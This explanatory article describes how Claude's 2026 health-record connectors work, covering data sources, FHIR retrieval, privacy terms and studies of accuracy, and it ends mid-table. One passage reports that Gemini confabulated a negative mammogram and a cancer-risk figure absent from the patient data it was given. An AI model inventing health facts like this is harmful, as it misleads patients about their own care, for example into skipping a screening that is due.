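# Connecting personal health records to Claude: how it works, what Claude does with them, and how well

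## What Anthropic released in January 2026

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, offers its Claude family of language models to the public as a chatbot, also named Claude. Individuals can use a free version or subscribe to the paid Pro and Max plans. IntuitionLabs' *Is Claude HIPAA Compliant?* (2026) lists individual plans at $0 to $100 or more a month as of July 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic gave Pro and Max subscribers in the United States a way to let Claude read their medical records, lab results and the measurements their phones and watches collect. Such a link is a health-record connection, which the user has to switch on and can switch off again.

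At launch, Anthropic named four uses for these connections: summarizing a medical history, explaining test results in plain language, looking for patterns across fitness and health data, and preparing questions for an appointment. People could already get some of this by copying a lab report into the chat. A connection removes that step and lets Claude read entries the person has forgotten or wouldn't think to mention.

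### Records in many places

The United States has no single national medical record. Hospitals, specialists and laboratories each keep their own file on a patient, and many let the patient see it through a patient portal, the provider's own website or app. Someone who has changed doctors twice and had surgery in another city may need four logins to see their whole history. Pennic (2026), in *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude*, called these separate files "data silos". Amol Avasare, a product lead at Anthropic, likewise told Fortune that records are so dispersed that it is hard to get a complete view (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*).

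One remedy is a personal health record, a copy of the medical information that the person holds or controls, often drawn from several providers. Access to such records has spread, but people have taken less interest in them than their promoters expected. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research, suggests that this is because the contents are complex and people may find the records hard to use and of little benefit. Even after the records are gathered, their owner still has to make sense of them. Anthropic left the gathering to other companies and offered Claude to help explain the records.

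### The four connections

HealthEx is a startup that brings a person's electronic health records together in one place and lets the person control who sees them. It works with Claude through a connector, an add-on that lets Claude request data from another company's service during a conversation. According to Kahn, a subscriber turns on the HealthEx connector, verifies their identity and links their portal logins. Kahn wrote that HealthEx can draw on more than 50,000 "health systems", while Pennic called them "provider organizations". Pennic's wording is more plausible because the US has only about 6,000 hospitals, so the count must include many clinics and practices. Anthropic's *HealthEx*, the connector's page in the Claude directory, lists nine tools, including separate ones for medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunizations and diagnosed conditions.

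Function Health sells memberships built around lab testing, so its connection is useful only to members. Anthropic's *Function Health* says membership includes more than 160 lab tests a year and lists three tools: a health summary, the member's biomarkers (the measured values) and an action or meal plan. In its January press release, Function said the connector transmitted only summary-level data. In August, the company again announced a connector, this time for ChatGPT and Perplexity as well as Claude. Function's *Millions of Americans Are Already Using AI for Health Questions* (2026) says this connector carries lab results and clinician-reviewed notes, which suggests that Claude may now receive more from Function than it did at launch.

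The other two connections supply wearable data, or measurements from a watch, ring or phone, such as steps, sleep and heart rate. Apple Health stores these on an iPhone. Health Connect stores them on Android, pooling data from apps such as Fitbit, Samsung Health and Google Fit. Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* lists what Claude can read from Apple Health: activity, workouts, vital signs (including blood pressure and blood oxygen), body measurements, sleep and nutrition. Anthropic's *Use Claude with Android apps* gives a nearly identical list. Claude cannot add or change entries on either system.

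Neither list includes diagnoses, prescriptions or laboratory results, so a subscriber who connects only a phone gives Claude fitness data but no medical history. To summarize a user's medical history or explain test results, Claude needs HealthEx, Function or documents that the user uploads. Some launch coverage obscured this. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* told readers that Claude could do both once connected.

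### The dates

Anthropic made the announcement on Sunday, January 11, 2026, just before the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference opened in San Francisco. The HealthEx and Function connectors became available that day in beta, a public trial version.

The release dates for the phone connections are less clear. Anthropic wrote that Apple Health and Health Connect were rolling out "this week", while Kahn, writing on the Sunday, said they would reach testers "next week". Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list health and fitness data on mobile under January 12. But Claude's official account announced that all four connections were "now available in beta" in a post dated January 20, as reproduced in Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* (2026). On January 22, MacRumors still described the Apple Health beta as rolling out that week. Most likely, the release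 was gradual, beginning around January 12 and reaching most eligible subscribers between January 20 and 22.

### The hospital tools announced alongside

Most of what Anthropic announced on January 11 was for organizations. Claude for Healthcare is a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and health technology companies. It links Claude to the Medicare agency's database of coverage rules, the standard ICD-10 codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the national registry of providers. Anthropic proposed using it to review requests for prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment), appeal denied claims and sort patients' messages by urgency. Hospitals and insurers do this work, and the patient may never see Claude.

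The term "HIPAA-ready" applies to these organizational products. HIPAA is the US law that requires providers, insurers and their contractors to protect health information, and it generally does not cover consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, an organization on the Enterprise plan can accept a Business Associate Agreement, the contract HIPAA requires when an outside company handles patient data for a hospital or insurer. The agreement covers only some of Claude's features and is not available on Free, Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plans.

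When a hospital's billing staff process a patient's cholesterol result through a properly configured Enterprise account, Anthropic handles it under a HIPAA contract. No such contract applies when the patient opens the same result through HealthEx on a Pro subscription, and the patient relies mainly on Anthropic's own privacy promises and whatever other laws cover consumer data. Early coverage did not make this distinction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push* (2026) reported a single HIPAA-compliant offering for hospitals, medical providers and consumers.

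Anthropic's current product page for Claude for Healthcare, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, is aimed at organizations. It directs customers to the Enterprise plan and the developer platform, and mentions Function, HealthEx, Apple Health and Health Connect only in a list of data partners.

### The evidence at launch

Anthropic supported the whole release, both the hospital tools and the consumer connections, with results for Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model. It cited two medical benchmarks. MedCalc measures accuracy in medical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood values, and the model could write and run Python code to get the answer. MedAgentBench, from Stanford, measures whether a model can use software tools to complete medical tasks with several steps. Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as a major step forward on such simulations.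 It also reported that the model gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on the company's internal honesty tests, and saw this as progress against factual hallucination, or stating false things with confidence.

These results bear only indirectly on the consumer feature. Someone who asks about their own record brings a vague question and an incomplete file, and may not notice a wrong answer. Neither benchmark, as Anthropic described it, included such a user. The honesty tests are more relevant because patients should fear invented answers, but Anthropic did not describe them as testing answers drawn from a supplied record. A model can know more facts about cholesterol and still misreport the cholesterol figure in a patient's record.

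Anthropic tested the models with tools switched on and with extended thinking, which allowed up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Subscribers choose among several models in the app, and Anthropic did not tie the health connections to Opus 4.5 or to those settings, so subscribers may be using a different setup from the one tested.

In May 2026, Sayres and colleagues wrote that several companies already let users connect their health records, but that no one had thoroughly studied how well models answer when given complex records. Their study used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, so its results are evidence about the general method, not about Claude.

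Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, on February 5, less than four weeks after the announcement. The release notes also list Opus 4.7 in April, Opus 4.8 in May, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, along with new models in other lines. In the notes' short descriptions, Anthropic says the later Opus versions are better at coding, reasoning, vision and office work, but gives no health results. They may well handle medical records better than Opus 4.5 did, but the launch figures cannot show by how much.

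### ChatGPT Health and the size of the audience

OpenAI had announced a similar product four days before Anthropic. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on January 7, described a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records, Apple Health and apps such as Function and MyFitnessPal. The product opened to a small group from a waitlist, and the record connections worked only in the United States. OpenAI's supporting evidence was closer to the consumer's situation than Anthropic's because its HealthBench test scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. The separate space proved awkward, since people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. When OpenAI opened the product to US adults on July 23, it let ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission (*Launching Health in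 ChatGPT*, 2026). The product is free, unlike Claude's phone connections, and OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* now lists Android and desktop support alongside the web and iPhone.

The audience for such products is already large. OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week worldwide asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January, and more than 300 million in July. Sayres and colleagues cite a survey by Montero and colleagues in which about a third of US adults had asked a chatbot health questions in the past year. Of that group, 41% had uploaded personal medical information, which is roughly one US adult in seven. Another survey they cite, by Pasquini and colleagues, found that 22% of US adults get health information from chatbots. The wording may explain much of the gap between a third and 22%, because someone who asked a single question in a year might not describe a chatbot as a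 source of health information.

None of these figures measures how many people have connected a record to Claude, and Claude's share is probably small. In a January 2026 survey reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, 84% of consumers who use AI for health information used ChatGPT, and Gemini came next at 49%. Better data on behavior may come from a study Apple launched in November to examine how people use conversational health tools. Apple aims to recruit 200,000 people in the United States, according to Landi (2026) in *HLTH26*.

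### Who can use the connections now

By late 2026 the terms had barely moved.

| Connection | Beta opened | Most recent stated terms | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthEx | January 11 | Pro and Max, US only (January 2026) | Desktop; mobile in beta |
| Function Health | January 11 | Pro and Max, US only (January 2026); Function membership | Desktop; mobile in beta |
| Apple Health | January 12 to 22 | Beta, Pro and Max, US only (current help page) | Claude app on iPhone |
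| Health Connect | January 12 to 22 | Beta, Pro and Max, US only (current help page) | Claude app on Android 14 or later |

The phone terms are recent. Both help pages refer to a memory setting for sensitive topics introduced on August 25, so Anthropic has revised the pages since then.

It is less clear who can use HealthEx and Function. Their directory pages name no plan or country. Anthropic's undated post *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* states that connectors "are available on all plans" but doesn't make clear whether that includes these two. Free users may therefore be able to add them, but Anthropic's last specific statement restricts them to Pro and Max users in the United States.

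It is also unclear whether subscribers to Ultra, a newer individual plan, can connect health records. The health help pages still list only Pro and Max, although the release notes list Pro, Max and Ultra as eligible for the tool for linking bank accounts that Anthropic launched in November. The release notes up to November 12 don't mention a wider release of the health connections.

In January 2026, Anthropic's health lead, Syed Mohiuddin, said that AI can already help with administrative work, but that acting on a patient's behalf would require more complete records and stronger validation (Deans, 2026, *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*).

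## How a record reaches Claude

When a user connects health records to Claude, the records stay with another company or on the user's phone until they ask a question that needs the data. Claude then requests some of the data, and the results enter the conversation as text.

Users can also upload a record themselves, in which case Claude receives only the file they choose. A PDF of March's blood results won't include the repeat test from May, whereas a connection can return both if the clinic's system has passed them on. But people can upload records from any clinic, including those that no connection covers.

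A connection is also separate from Claude's memory, the feature that carries notes from earlier chats into new ones. HealthEx (2026) said in its launch press release that Claude does not store connected health data in its memory. Claude therefore has to fetch the record again in a new conversation. Fetching a record also does not train Claude. In training, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers by running large amounts of text through it, and Anthropic says it does not use health data for this.

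### From the clinic to HealthEx

The user starts setup in Claude. According to Anthropic's general instructions for connectors, the user finds the service in a directory, selects a button to connect, signs in on the service's own page and approves the requested access.

HealthEx also has to verify the user's identity, because anyone who could pass as a patient could collect that patient's whole history. CLEAR, the identity company known for its airport lanes, does this by checking the user's government ID and a biometric, such as a face scan. Fierce Healthcare reported that CLEAR meets Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2), a federal standard for confirming that a real person owns the identity they present.

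Next, HealthEx has to find the records. Apps can get a patient's data through insurers' claims, providers' record systems or TEFCA, according to the *FAQ* of Flexpa, a company that sells such access. HealthEx's press release mentions only the record systems and TEFCA.

To connect a provider's record system, the user names the hospital and signs in with their portal password. The system then releases the record in FHIR, the standard format US health systems use to exchange records as separate items, such as one medication or one lab result.

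TEFCA is the US federal framework that lets separate health-record networks exchange data under common rules. In August 2025, Fierce Healthcare put its membership at 9,200 organizations, with more than 41,000 connections to clinicians, hospitals and other providers. The part of TEFCA that matters here is Individual Access Services, through which people use an app they choose to obtain their own records. Epic, which makes record software for many large US hospitals, describes the process for a patient who can't remember where they had care:

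1. The patient registers with the app and passes the IAL2 check.
2. The app's network sends Epic's network a query about the patient, whose past addresses help to suggest where they had care.
3. Epic's network returns a list of organizations likely to hold that patient's records.
4. The app looks up the FHIR address of each organization.
5. The patient signs in to each organization with their credentials for MyChart, Epic's patient portal, and the app receives a digital pass for requesting the data.

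The last step ensures that the app retrieves the right person's record, but it requires logins that a national search might have made unnecessary. Epic plans to let patients share records from all their linked organizations at once through a service called MyChart Central, starting in late 2026.

Epic's sign-in rule may explain why HealthEx has described its process in different ways. In August 2025, the company showed that it could retrieve records held by athenahealth, another maker of record software, without requiring several portal logins. Five months later, its instructions for Claude users included linking their portal logins. In July 2026, it introduced HealthEx Wallet, a web app that queries providers nationwide after users prove their identity, according to HIT Consultant's *HealthEx Unveils TEFCA-Accredited HealthEx Wallet & Partners with Sharecare* (2026). Wallet is a separate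 product, so people who connect HealthEx to Claude may still have to sign in to each portal.

The network was also very new when Claude's connector launched. John Blair, who runs MedAllies, one of the TEFCA networks, told Fierce Healthcare in August 2025 that doctors and hospitals requested records for treatment several million times a day. He put requests from individuals at "a couple a day", though he expected them to approach a million by the end of that year.

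In *Claude Healthcare quick impressions*, the blogger evestel describes trying the HealthEx connector in the week after launch and getting repeated timeouts and 16 prompts. Evestel did get records by logging in to two health systems individually, but several years of lab results were missing because the connection did not reach Medent, the smaller record system evestel's primary care doctor used. This is one person's experience of a new beta, and HealthEx may since have reduced the number of prompts. The missing lab results are the more serious problem, because a summary of records from the two connected systems would have looked complete to anyone who didn't know about the third.

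### Merging the records

HealthEx combines the data it collects into a single record. According to HLTH (2025), it accepts both FHIR items and consolidated clinical documents, an older format that packages a patient's information as a document. If two hospitals each list the same blood pressure drug, a merged record that shows it twice could suggest a double dose.

*HealthEx Connector Guide*, a third-party tutorial by Devarajan, says that HealthEx removes duplicates and standardizes entries before Claude receives them. It also says that setup takes about 15 minutes, that the records arrive 10 to 30 minutes later, and that they don't update automatically. These details are less certain because HealthEx itself has said only that setup takes minutes. If the tutorial is right about updates, a new blood test will be missing until the user asks HealthEx to refresh the record.

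Some kinds of data are also missing. In Healthcare Innovation's *HealthEx Expands Consumer Health Record Access with Wallet, Sharecare Integration*, HealthEx's chief executive, Priyanka Agarwal, listed wearable data and imaging among possible future additions. But Devarajan says HealthEx already retrieves imaging. Both accounts could be true if HealthEx now receives the radiologist's written report but not the scan itself.

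### What Claude can request from HealthEx

Claude accesses the merged record through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard developed by Anthropic that lets Claude call a connector's tools. HealthEx runs a server that offers Claude a set of named tools. When a question seems to need one, Claude writes a short request with the tool's name and any settings, such as a date range. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which Claude uses to write its answer.

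Anthropic gives only the names of HealthEx's nine tools, so the contents below are inferences from those names.

| Tool | Likely contents |
|---|---|
| `get_health_records` | Records of several kinds, or an overview |
| `get_medications` | Prescriptions and current drugs |
| `get_lab_results` | Blood, urine and other test results |
| `get_vitals` | Blood pressure, pulse, weight and similar readings |
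| `get_allergies` | Allergies and reactions |
| `get_immunizations` | Vaccines received |
| `get_conditions` | Diagnoses |
| `get_care_plan` | Planned treatment and goals |
| `search_health_data` | Entries that match a search |

No tool is named for procedures, visits or doctors' notes. HealthEx says users can let Claude see notes, so Claude presumably gets them through `get_health_records` or `search_health_data`. Anthropic warns that it does not control which tools a connector's developer offers and cannot verify that they will work as intended or stay the same.

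Users can restrict access in HealthEx by choosing which categories of their records Claude may see. In Claude, they can also turn the connector on or off for each conversation and set each tool to run automatically, only with approval or not at all. If they require approval, they can see which tool Claude is trying to use before any data is transferred.

### Function's lab results

Function's connector also uses MCP, but it initially gave Claude much less data. Function Health's *Claude Connector*, the documentation for the January 2026 version, states that individual test values never pass through the connector. One tool returns an overall summary, such as "87 biomarkers: 72 in range, 15 out of range". Another answers questions about a specific area, so a question about heart health might return 12 biomarkers, with 10 in range and two out. Claude would know that two heart-related results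 were out of range, but not which two or by how much. The third tool returns the member's nutrition plan, with calorie targets and recipes.

In August, Function announced a fuller connector that includes the member's history over time. Pennic (2026), in *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity*, reported that it includes numerical values and works with Claude as a remote MCP connector. If so, Claude can now compare a member's cholesterol figures from year to year. Yet Anthropic was still listing the same three tools in November, and Function's documentation still describes the January version. Either these descriptions are out of date or the fuller data have not reached every Claude user. A member can check by asking Claude for one exact value, such as their latest ferritin (a measure of stored iron), and comparing the answer with the figure in Function's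 app.

Even the fuller version includes only what Function holds. Neither announcement mentions prescriptions, hospital diagnoses or tests a member's own doctor ordered from another laboratory.

### Data on the phone

The Claude app needs the user's permission to read Apple Health or Health Connect. The user doesn't have to search for a hospital or link a portal. An app must ask for the data it wants, and the user can allow some types and refuse others, such as sharing sleep and steps but not body weight.

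The Health app on an iPhone may hold more than Claude can read. The app can download clinical records from participating hospitals, according to Apple's *Health App & Privacy*, and it can store medications the user has entered. Apple also notes that other companies' apps may not have access to some types of data. Claude gets no lab results from Apple Health, so it can't see a cholesterol result that appears in the Health app, even after the user connects the app to Claude.

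Android is similar. Health Connect covers mostly wellness and fitness data, but Google's *Medical Records* describes an extension for basic medical data in FHIR format. Google's *Medical Records data format* shows a separate read permission for each category of medical data, such as vaccines, procedures or visits. Anthropic's list for Android doesn't mention these categories either.

Health Connect also limits how far back an app can read. By default, the limit is 30 days before the user first granted the app permission, according to Google's developer guidance. Reading older data requires a separate history permission. Without it, a user who connected on January 20, 2026 would give Claude data only from December 21, 2025 onward, even if their watch had recorded five years of heart rates. Deleting and reinstalling the app resets the starting date. Before asking for a trend over several years,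 it helps to check the date of the oldest reading Claude can find.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user with HealthEx connected asks, "Has my cholesterol changed since 2023?" Cholesterol is measured with a blood test, so the natural tool is `get_lab_results`. Claude calls it, with a date range if the tool accepts one, and HealthEx searches the merged record.

In FHIR, each result is a separate item with the name of the test, its value and unit, and the date. It may also include the lab's reference range, which usually covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people. In this invented example, the reply includes three results for LDL, the cholesterol that contributes most to clogged arteries: 142 mg/dL in March 2023, 128 in October 2024 and 97 in February 2026. Claude can answer that LDL has fallen by 45 mg/dL, or about a third.

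The conversation now contains the question, the tool's output and Claude's answer. If the tool returned every lab result since 2023, the conversation also contains the kidney and thyroid results, although the user asked only about cholesterol. The rest of the record stays with HealthEx. If the user then asks why their cholesterol fell, Claude needs to call `get_medications`, which might show that a doctor prescribed a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in late 2024.

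The same question gets a different answer from each source:

| Source | What Claude would have to work with |
|---|---|
| HealthEx | Dated values from the providers the user has linked |
| Function, January version | Counts of heart biomarkers in and out of range |
| Function, August version | Dated values from Function's own tests |
| Apple Health or Health Connect | No cholesterol values |
| An uploaded lab report | Whatever values the file contains |

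The connection did not bring in some of evestel's test results, so evestel exported them from Medent and uploaded the files to Claude. Within seconds, Claude produced a chart of three years of cholesterol and other blood fats. Without those files, Claude could only have reported on the tests it found, and evestel would have had to notice that some were missing.

An empty reply from a tool is also hard to interpret. If it returns no cholesterol results, the user may never have had the test, their doctor's system may not be linked, or they may have kept their lab results private. Claude should therefore say that it found no result in the connected records, not that the user has never had the test.

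### Does Claude request only what is relevant?

Kahn reported that, to protect privacy, Claude requests only those parts of the record that seem to bear on the question, which might be doctors' notes, new test results, allergies or a drug list. If it's unclear what is relevant, Claude can ask whether the user wants to look further back, according to Amol Avasare of Anthropic. HealthEx likewise said that Claude retrieves only the parts of the record needed for each question.

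Most of the listed tools cover one category each, which fits this account. But MCP doesn't require a connector to divide data that way. Flexpa, for example, offers a tool that returns a summary of all the patient's available data in one call. HealthEx's `get_health_records` may do something similar, and a request for a full medical history would give Claude good reason to use it. Anthropic and HealthEx have described how retrieval is meant to work, but neither gave figures for how often Claude requests more or less data than it needs.

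If Claude requests too little of a record, it can explain a result wrongly. For example, a man with type 2 diabetes usually has a blood glucose of about 130 mg/dL. On Monday, an orthopedist injects a steroid into his knee, and on Wednesday, a routine blood test shows glucose of 238 mg/dL. The injection is a likely cause, because steroid injections can raise blood glucose for several days, especially in people with diabetes.

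The man asks Claude why his glucose is so high. Lab results and diagnoses are the obvious categories of his record to check, and together they suggest his diabetes is getting worse. He might go to his next appointment expecting a stronger drug, even though his glucose could return to normal within a week.

Requesting his medications as well might not help, because FHIR stores prescriptions separately from drugs that staff give on site. The clinic may also have recorded the injection as a procedure or mentioned it only in a note, so Claude would have to look through procedures and notes from the days before the test. If the man never linked the orthopedist's portal, no tool could find the injection. An insurer's claim might show it, but HealthEx did not name claims among its sources.

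Avasare's safeguard, that Claude asks to look further when relevance isn't obvious, may fail here too, because the lab results look obviously relevant. Claude has to choose what to read before it knows what the record contains. It would do better to ask the man about recent illness, injections and new drugs before offering an explanation. He could also ask Claude to check everything recorded in the two weeks before the test.

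Retrieving the whole record every time would reduce this risk, but it would expose more private information and give the model more text to misread. For a long record, it may not be possible.

### Loading records or writing a query

Researchers can test how much of a record a model should load. In *FHIRPath-QA*, Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) compared two ways of answering questions from FHIR records. They used the records of 100 real patients, stripped of identifying details, from a hospital database that mainly covers intensive care and other inpatient treatment. They had GPT-4o reword each of 61 question templates in both a clinician's language and a patient's. Their benchmark has 2,095 questions with checked answers, 273 of which they used to compare the models.

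In the retrieval method, the model chose which kinds of FHIR items to load, then read them to find the answer. Of the two methods, this one is closer to what Claude does with HealthEx's category tools. In the query method, the model wrote an instruction in FHIRPath, a language for selecting items from FHIR data, and a computer ran it on the complete record, which the model never read. For example, an instruction to find the latest intravenous prescription selects prescriptions, keeps the intravenous ones, sorts them by date and takes the last.

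For o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, the query method needed 1,609 tokens per question on average, against 629,829 for retrieval, or about 391 times fewer. The other figures here are for questions in clinicians' language:

| o4-mini | Retrieval | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 36% | 9% |
| Correct answers, counting failures as wrong | 33% | 35% |
| Correct answers, leaving failures out | 51% | 39% |

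Retrieval failed when the records were too long for the model to accept at once, while a query failed when the model wrote invalid FHIRPath. The average token count for retrieval includes text from the oversized attempts, which the model never processed, so it overstates how much the model read.

The query method's large savings came with almost no improvement in accuracy. When the records fit in its input, o4-mini did better by reading them. GPT-4.1 mini, which accepts much longer inputs, failed less often with retrieval and reached 42% overall accuracy, the highest in the comparison. It reached 25% when it wrote queries. The scoring may have favored retrieval somewhat, because two of the researchers judged its written answers by hand, while query results had to match exactly.

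Training GPT-4o mini on example queries raised the query method's accuracy on new wordings of familiar questions from 27% to 79%. But accuracy fell on questions about kinds of FHIR items missing from the training examples.

The researchers did not test Claude, and the models they used are well behind those available in late 2026. Intensive care also produces far more data than most HealthEx users will have, so Claude should reach the length limit less often. The results do show that choosing categories may not keep a request small, since one category can contain thousands of readings. A precise query solves that problem but leaves out more of the surrounding record. In the knee injection example, a query for glucose values would return the reading of 238 and nothing about the steroid. The benchmark has no such cases because it includes only factual questions that a single query can answer.

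Models can get dates wrong even in simple questions. In some of the trained models, up to 30% of errors came from queries that were correct except for the date. One question asked when a patient had last received an intravenous prescription "until last year", with the current date set in September 2137 because the database shifts its dates into the future to protect patients. The search should have stopped at the end of 2136, but the model searched to the end of 2137 and returned a prescription from September 2137. A question about cholesterol "since 2023" also has to be converted into a date range, and an error could drop the earliest result, which the user needs for the comparison.

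## Summarizing a medical history

A medical history can run to hundreds of entries over decades, and a summary reduces it to what a reader needs now. Anthropic listed this use first when it introduced the health connections.

A good summary must match the record, including its level of certainty. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy", which turns a tentative observation into an established condition. The summary must also distinguish current drugs and illnesses from past ones. It must include everything that matters to its reader. For example, an anesthetist needs to know about a bad reaction to anesthesia in 1998, but a physical therapist probably doesn't. It must also state any gaps, such as missing records from a clinic.

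Summarizing a medical history takes much more judgment than listing its entries. If one clinic lists a drug as active and another has stopped it, a list can show both entries and still be accurate. To summarize them, Claude has to work out which is right or point out that they disagree.

Unlike a summary, a diagnosis adds a conclusion that no clinician has recorded. "Your hemoglobin fell from 13.1 to 10.9 over two years, and you reported fatigue at three visits" is a summary, but adding "You have iron deficiency" would be a diagnosis unless a doctor had already recorded it.

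### The case for connecting a record

In Fortune (2026), Amol Avasare of Anthropic said that people who connect HealthEx can get answers "grounded in their own health history". Grounding means basing an answer on the supplied data, so that a reader can trace each personal claim to an entry. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. Useful answers to health questions depend on facts about the person asking.
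2. People often don't know which facts matter, so they leave some out.
3. The medical record contains those facts.
4. A model that reads the record will therefore give better answers.

Some questions, such as what ferritin is, can be answered without a person's record. But a record can improve the answer to a similarly general question. Sayres and colleagues paired "What is the clinical significance of tachycardia?" with the record of a 16-year-old girl who had a persistently fast heart rate (tachycardia), weight loss and chronic fatigue. Without the record, Google's Gemini described the condition and its usual causes, and the answer was rated "slightly helpful". With her full notes, Gemini suggested that the fast pulse might be a clue to her other symptoms and explained the thyroid and blood tests her doctor had ordered. That answer was rated "extremely helpful".

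Another of their cases supports the claim that people leave out important facts. A woman wanted an alternative to Keppra, a seizure drug, because it made her drowsy and she wanted to drink wine a couple of times a week. She didn't mention that she also took Xanax and Suboxone, which are sedating. Gemini discussed only Keppra and its substitutes when it didn't have her record, but with the record it warned that the combination of drugs might be causing her drowsiness and that alcohol would add to the danger.

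A model could also have learned this without a connected record, by asking what else she took. Sayres and colleagues note that models can do well when they have all the details of a case but fail to get those details from users. Their study did not compare reading a record with asking good questions, so it doesn't show which works better.

The woman's record was also incomplete. It did not list Keppra, and her latest neurology note recorded that she preferred not to start seizure medication right away. Gemini could take the drug into account only because she mentioned it. The blogger evestel, whose main doctor's system HealthEx could not connect to, called the resulting data "hollow".

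Records also contain mistakes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, sent a survey to 136,815 patients, and 29,656 responded. One in five patients who had read a visit note reported a mistake in it, and 40% of those patients thought the mistake was serious. The very serious mistakes most often involved diagnoses, medical history, drugs, examinations or test results. Some notes described the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body.

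Only about 22% of the patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. However, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, a smaller UK survey, found a similar rate, with 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) having noticed errors in their records. Both figures rely on what patients noticed, so they may include some mistaken reports and will leave out real errors that patients missed.

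Grounding a summary in the record doesn't protect against errors in the record itself. If a clinic has recorded someone else's diabetes in a patient's file, a summary that accurately reports the file will be wrong, and often only the patient can tell.

### Google's test

Even with an accurate record, a model has to find the relevant facts and use them correctly. Sayres and colleagues tested this in Gemini with 2,257 questions and 1,945 real patient records, with identifying details removed. About 880 of the questions were short web searches, 520 came from templates based on chatbot conversations, and 850 came from nurses' notes of patients' phone calls. They matched each question to a record it could plausibly have come from. For the phone calls, they cut off the record at the date of the call so that Gemini could not see what happened afterward.

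Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question under three conditions:

- with no record
- with a short profile, averaging 269 words, that gave the patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses and current drugs
- with the full clinical notes, averaging about 12,900 words

The raters always saw the full record, so they judged how well each answer served that particular patient. A generic answer that would satisfy most people could score badly.

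They used a rating scheme called SHARP, which stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, introduced it for health and wellness tools. Sayres and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. For overall helpfulness, 0 means "moderately helpful", 0.5 means "very helpful" and 1 means "extremely helpful". An automated rater, which is a language model with written grading instructions, scored all the answers. Clinicians scored the answers to 95 of the questions:

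| Mean score, 95 questions | No record | Short profile | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (clinicians) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Actionability (clinicians) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Motivation (clinicians) | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Freedom from harm (clinicians) | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with medical consensus (clinicians) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness (automated rater) | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

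For clinicians, personal information raised the typical answer from about "moderately helpful" to about "very helpful", a statistically significant gain for both the short profile and the full notes.

Clinicians saw no significant improvement in overall harm or accuracy. The likelihood of harm, a narrower safety measure, did improve significantly with full notes. Answers without a record already scored well on accuracy, so there was little room to improve. The 95 questions may also be too few to detect a modest gain in safety.

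The clearest gain was in helpfulness. Winslow and colleagues consider helpfulness more subjective than safety or accuracy, and they warn that raters may agree less about it.

The comparison was also slightly uneven because Gemini received detailed instructions to answer directly, explain its reasoning and consider other possible causes when it had a profile or notes, but only the question when it had no record. When the researchers added similar instructions to the no-record condition, the automated rater's helpfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.26, far below the 0.93 it gave answers based on the short profile. By this rater's scores, better instructions explain only a little of the gain.

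The results support connecting records when the question relates to the record. The researchers chose questions of this kind, and they caution that the findings don't extend to unrelated questions or to someone asking on behalf of a relative.

### A short profile or the whole record

The clinicians' scores for the short profile and the full notes did not differ significantly. If a 269-word profile really works as well as 12,900 words of notes, many people could get most of the benefit by typing their conditions and drugs into the chat. Subscribers who use HealthEx could share only those two categories and keep the rest of their record private.

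The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. With only 95 questions, the study could have missed a real difference. The automated rater gave higher scores to answers based on the full notes, though the gap across all the questions was small (0.95 against 0.92). Gemini also attempted more ambitious medical reasoning in those answers, so clinicians criticized them in more detail, which may have lowered their scores.

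The researchers also generated each short profile from the patient's full notes, whereas someone writing from memory might forget a drug or list one they stopped last year. The profile was in effect a summary of the record, so its good scores suggest how useful an accurate summary can be, but they don't show that Gemini or Claude can write one when a user asks. The study tested answers to questions, which often draw on only a few entries, while a summary of a whole history has to weigh all of them.

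A short profile also doesn't help with questions about anything it leaves out. One patient asked for her mammogram results on December 24, 2018. Given a profile that contained no mammogram, Gemini answered that a screening on December 21 had been negative and that her 10-year risk of breast cancer was 2.1%, compared with an average of 3.5% for her age. Gemini confabulated all of this, meaning that it stated details that were not in the data it had.

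With the full notes, Gemini correctly answered that there was no mammogram result and that the test had been due since November 15. It also found that the patient's sister had developed breast cancer at 43 and that the patient had a 6 mm lung nodule that needed a follow-up scan. The invented answer could have led the patient to skip an overdue screening.

### How the answers went wrong

Sayres and colleagues also checked in more detail how Gemini used the record when it answered from a profile or notes. The table shows the share of these answers in which the automated rater found a problem. Each range spans the results for the three sources of questions.

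| Problem | Short profile | Full notes |
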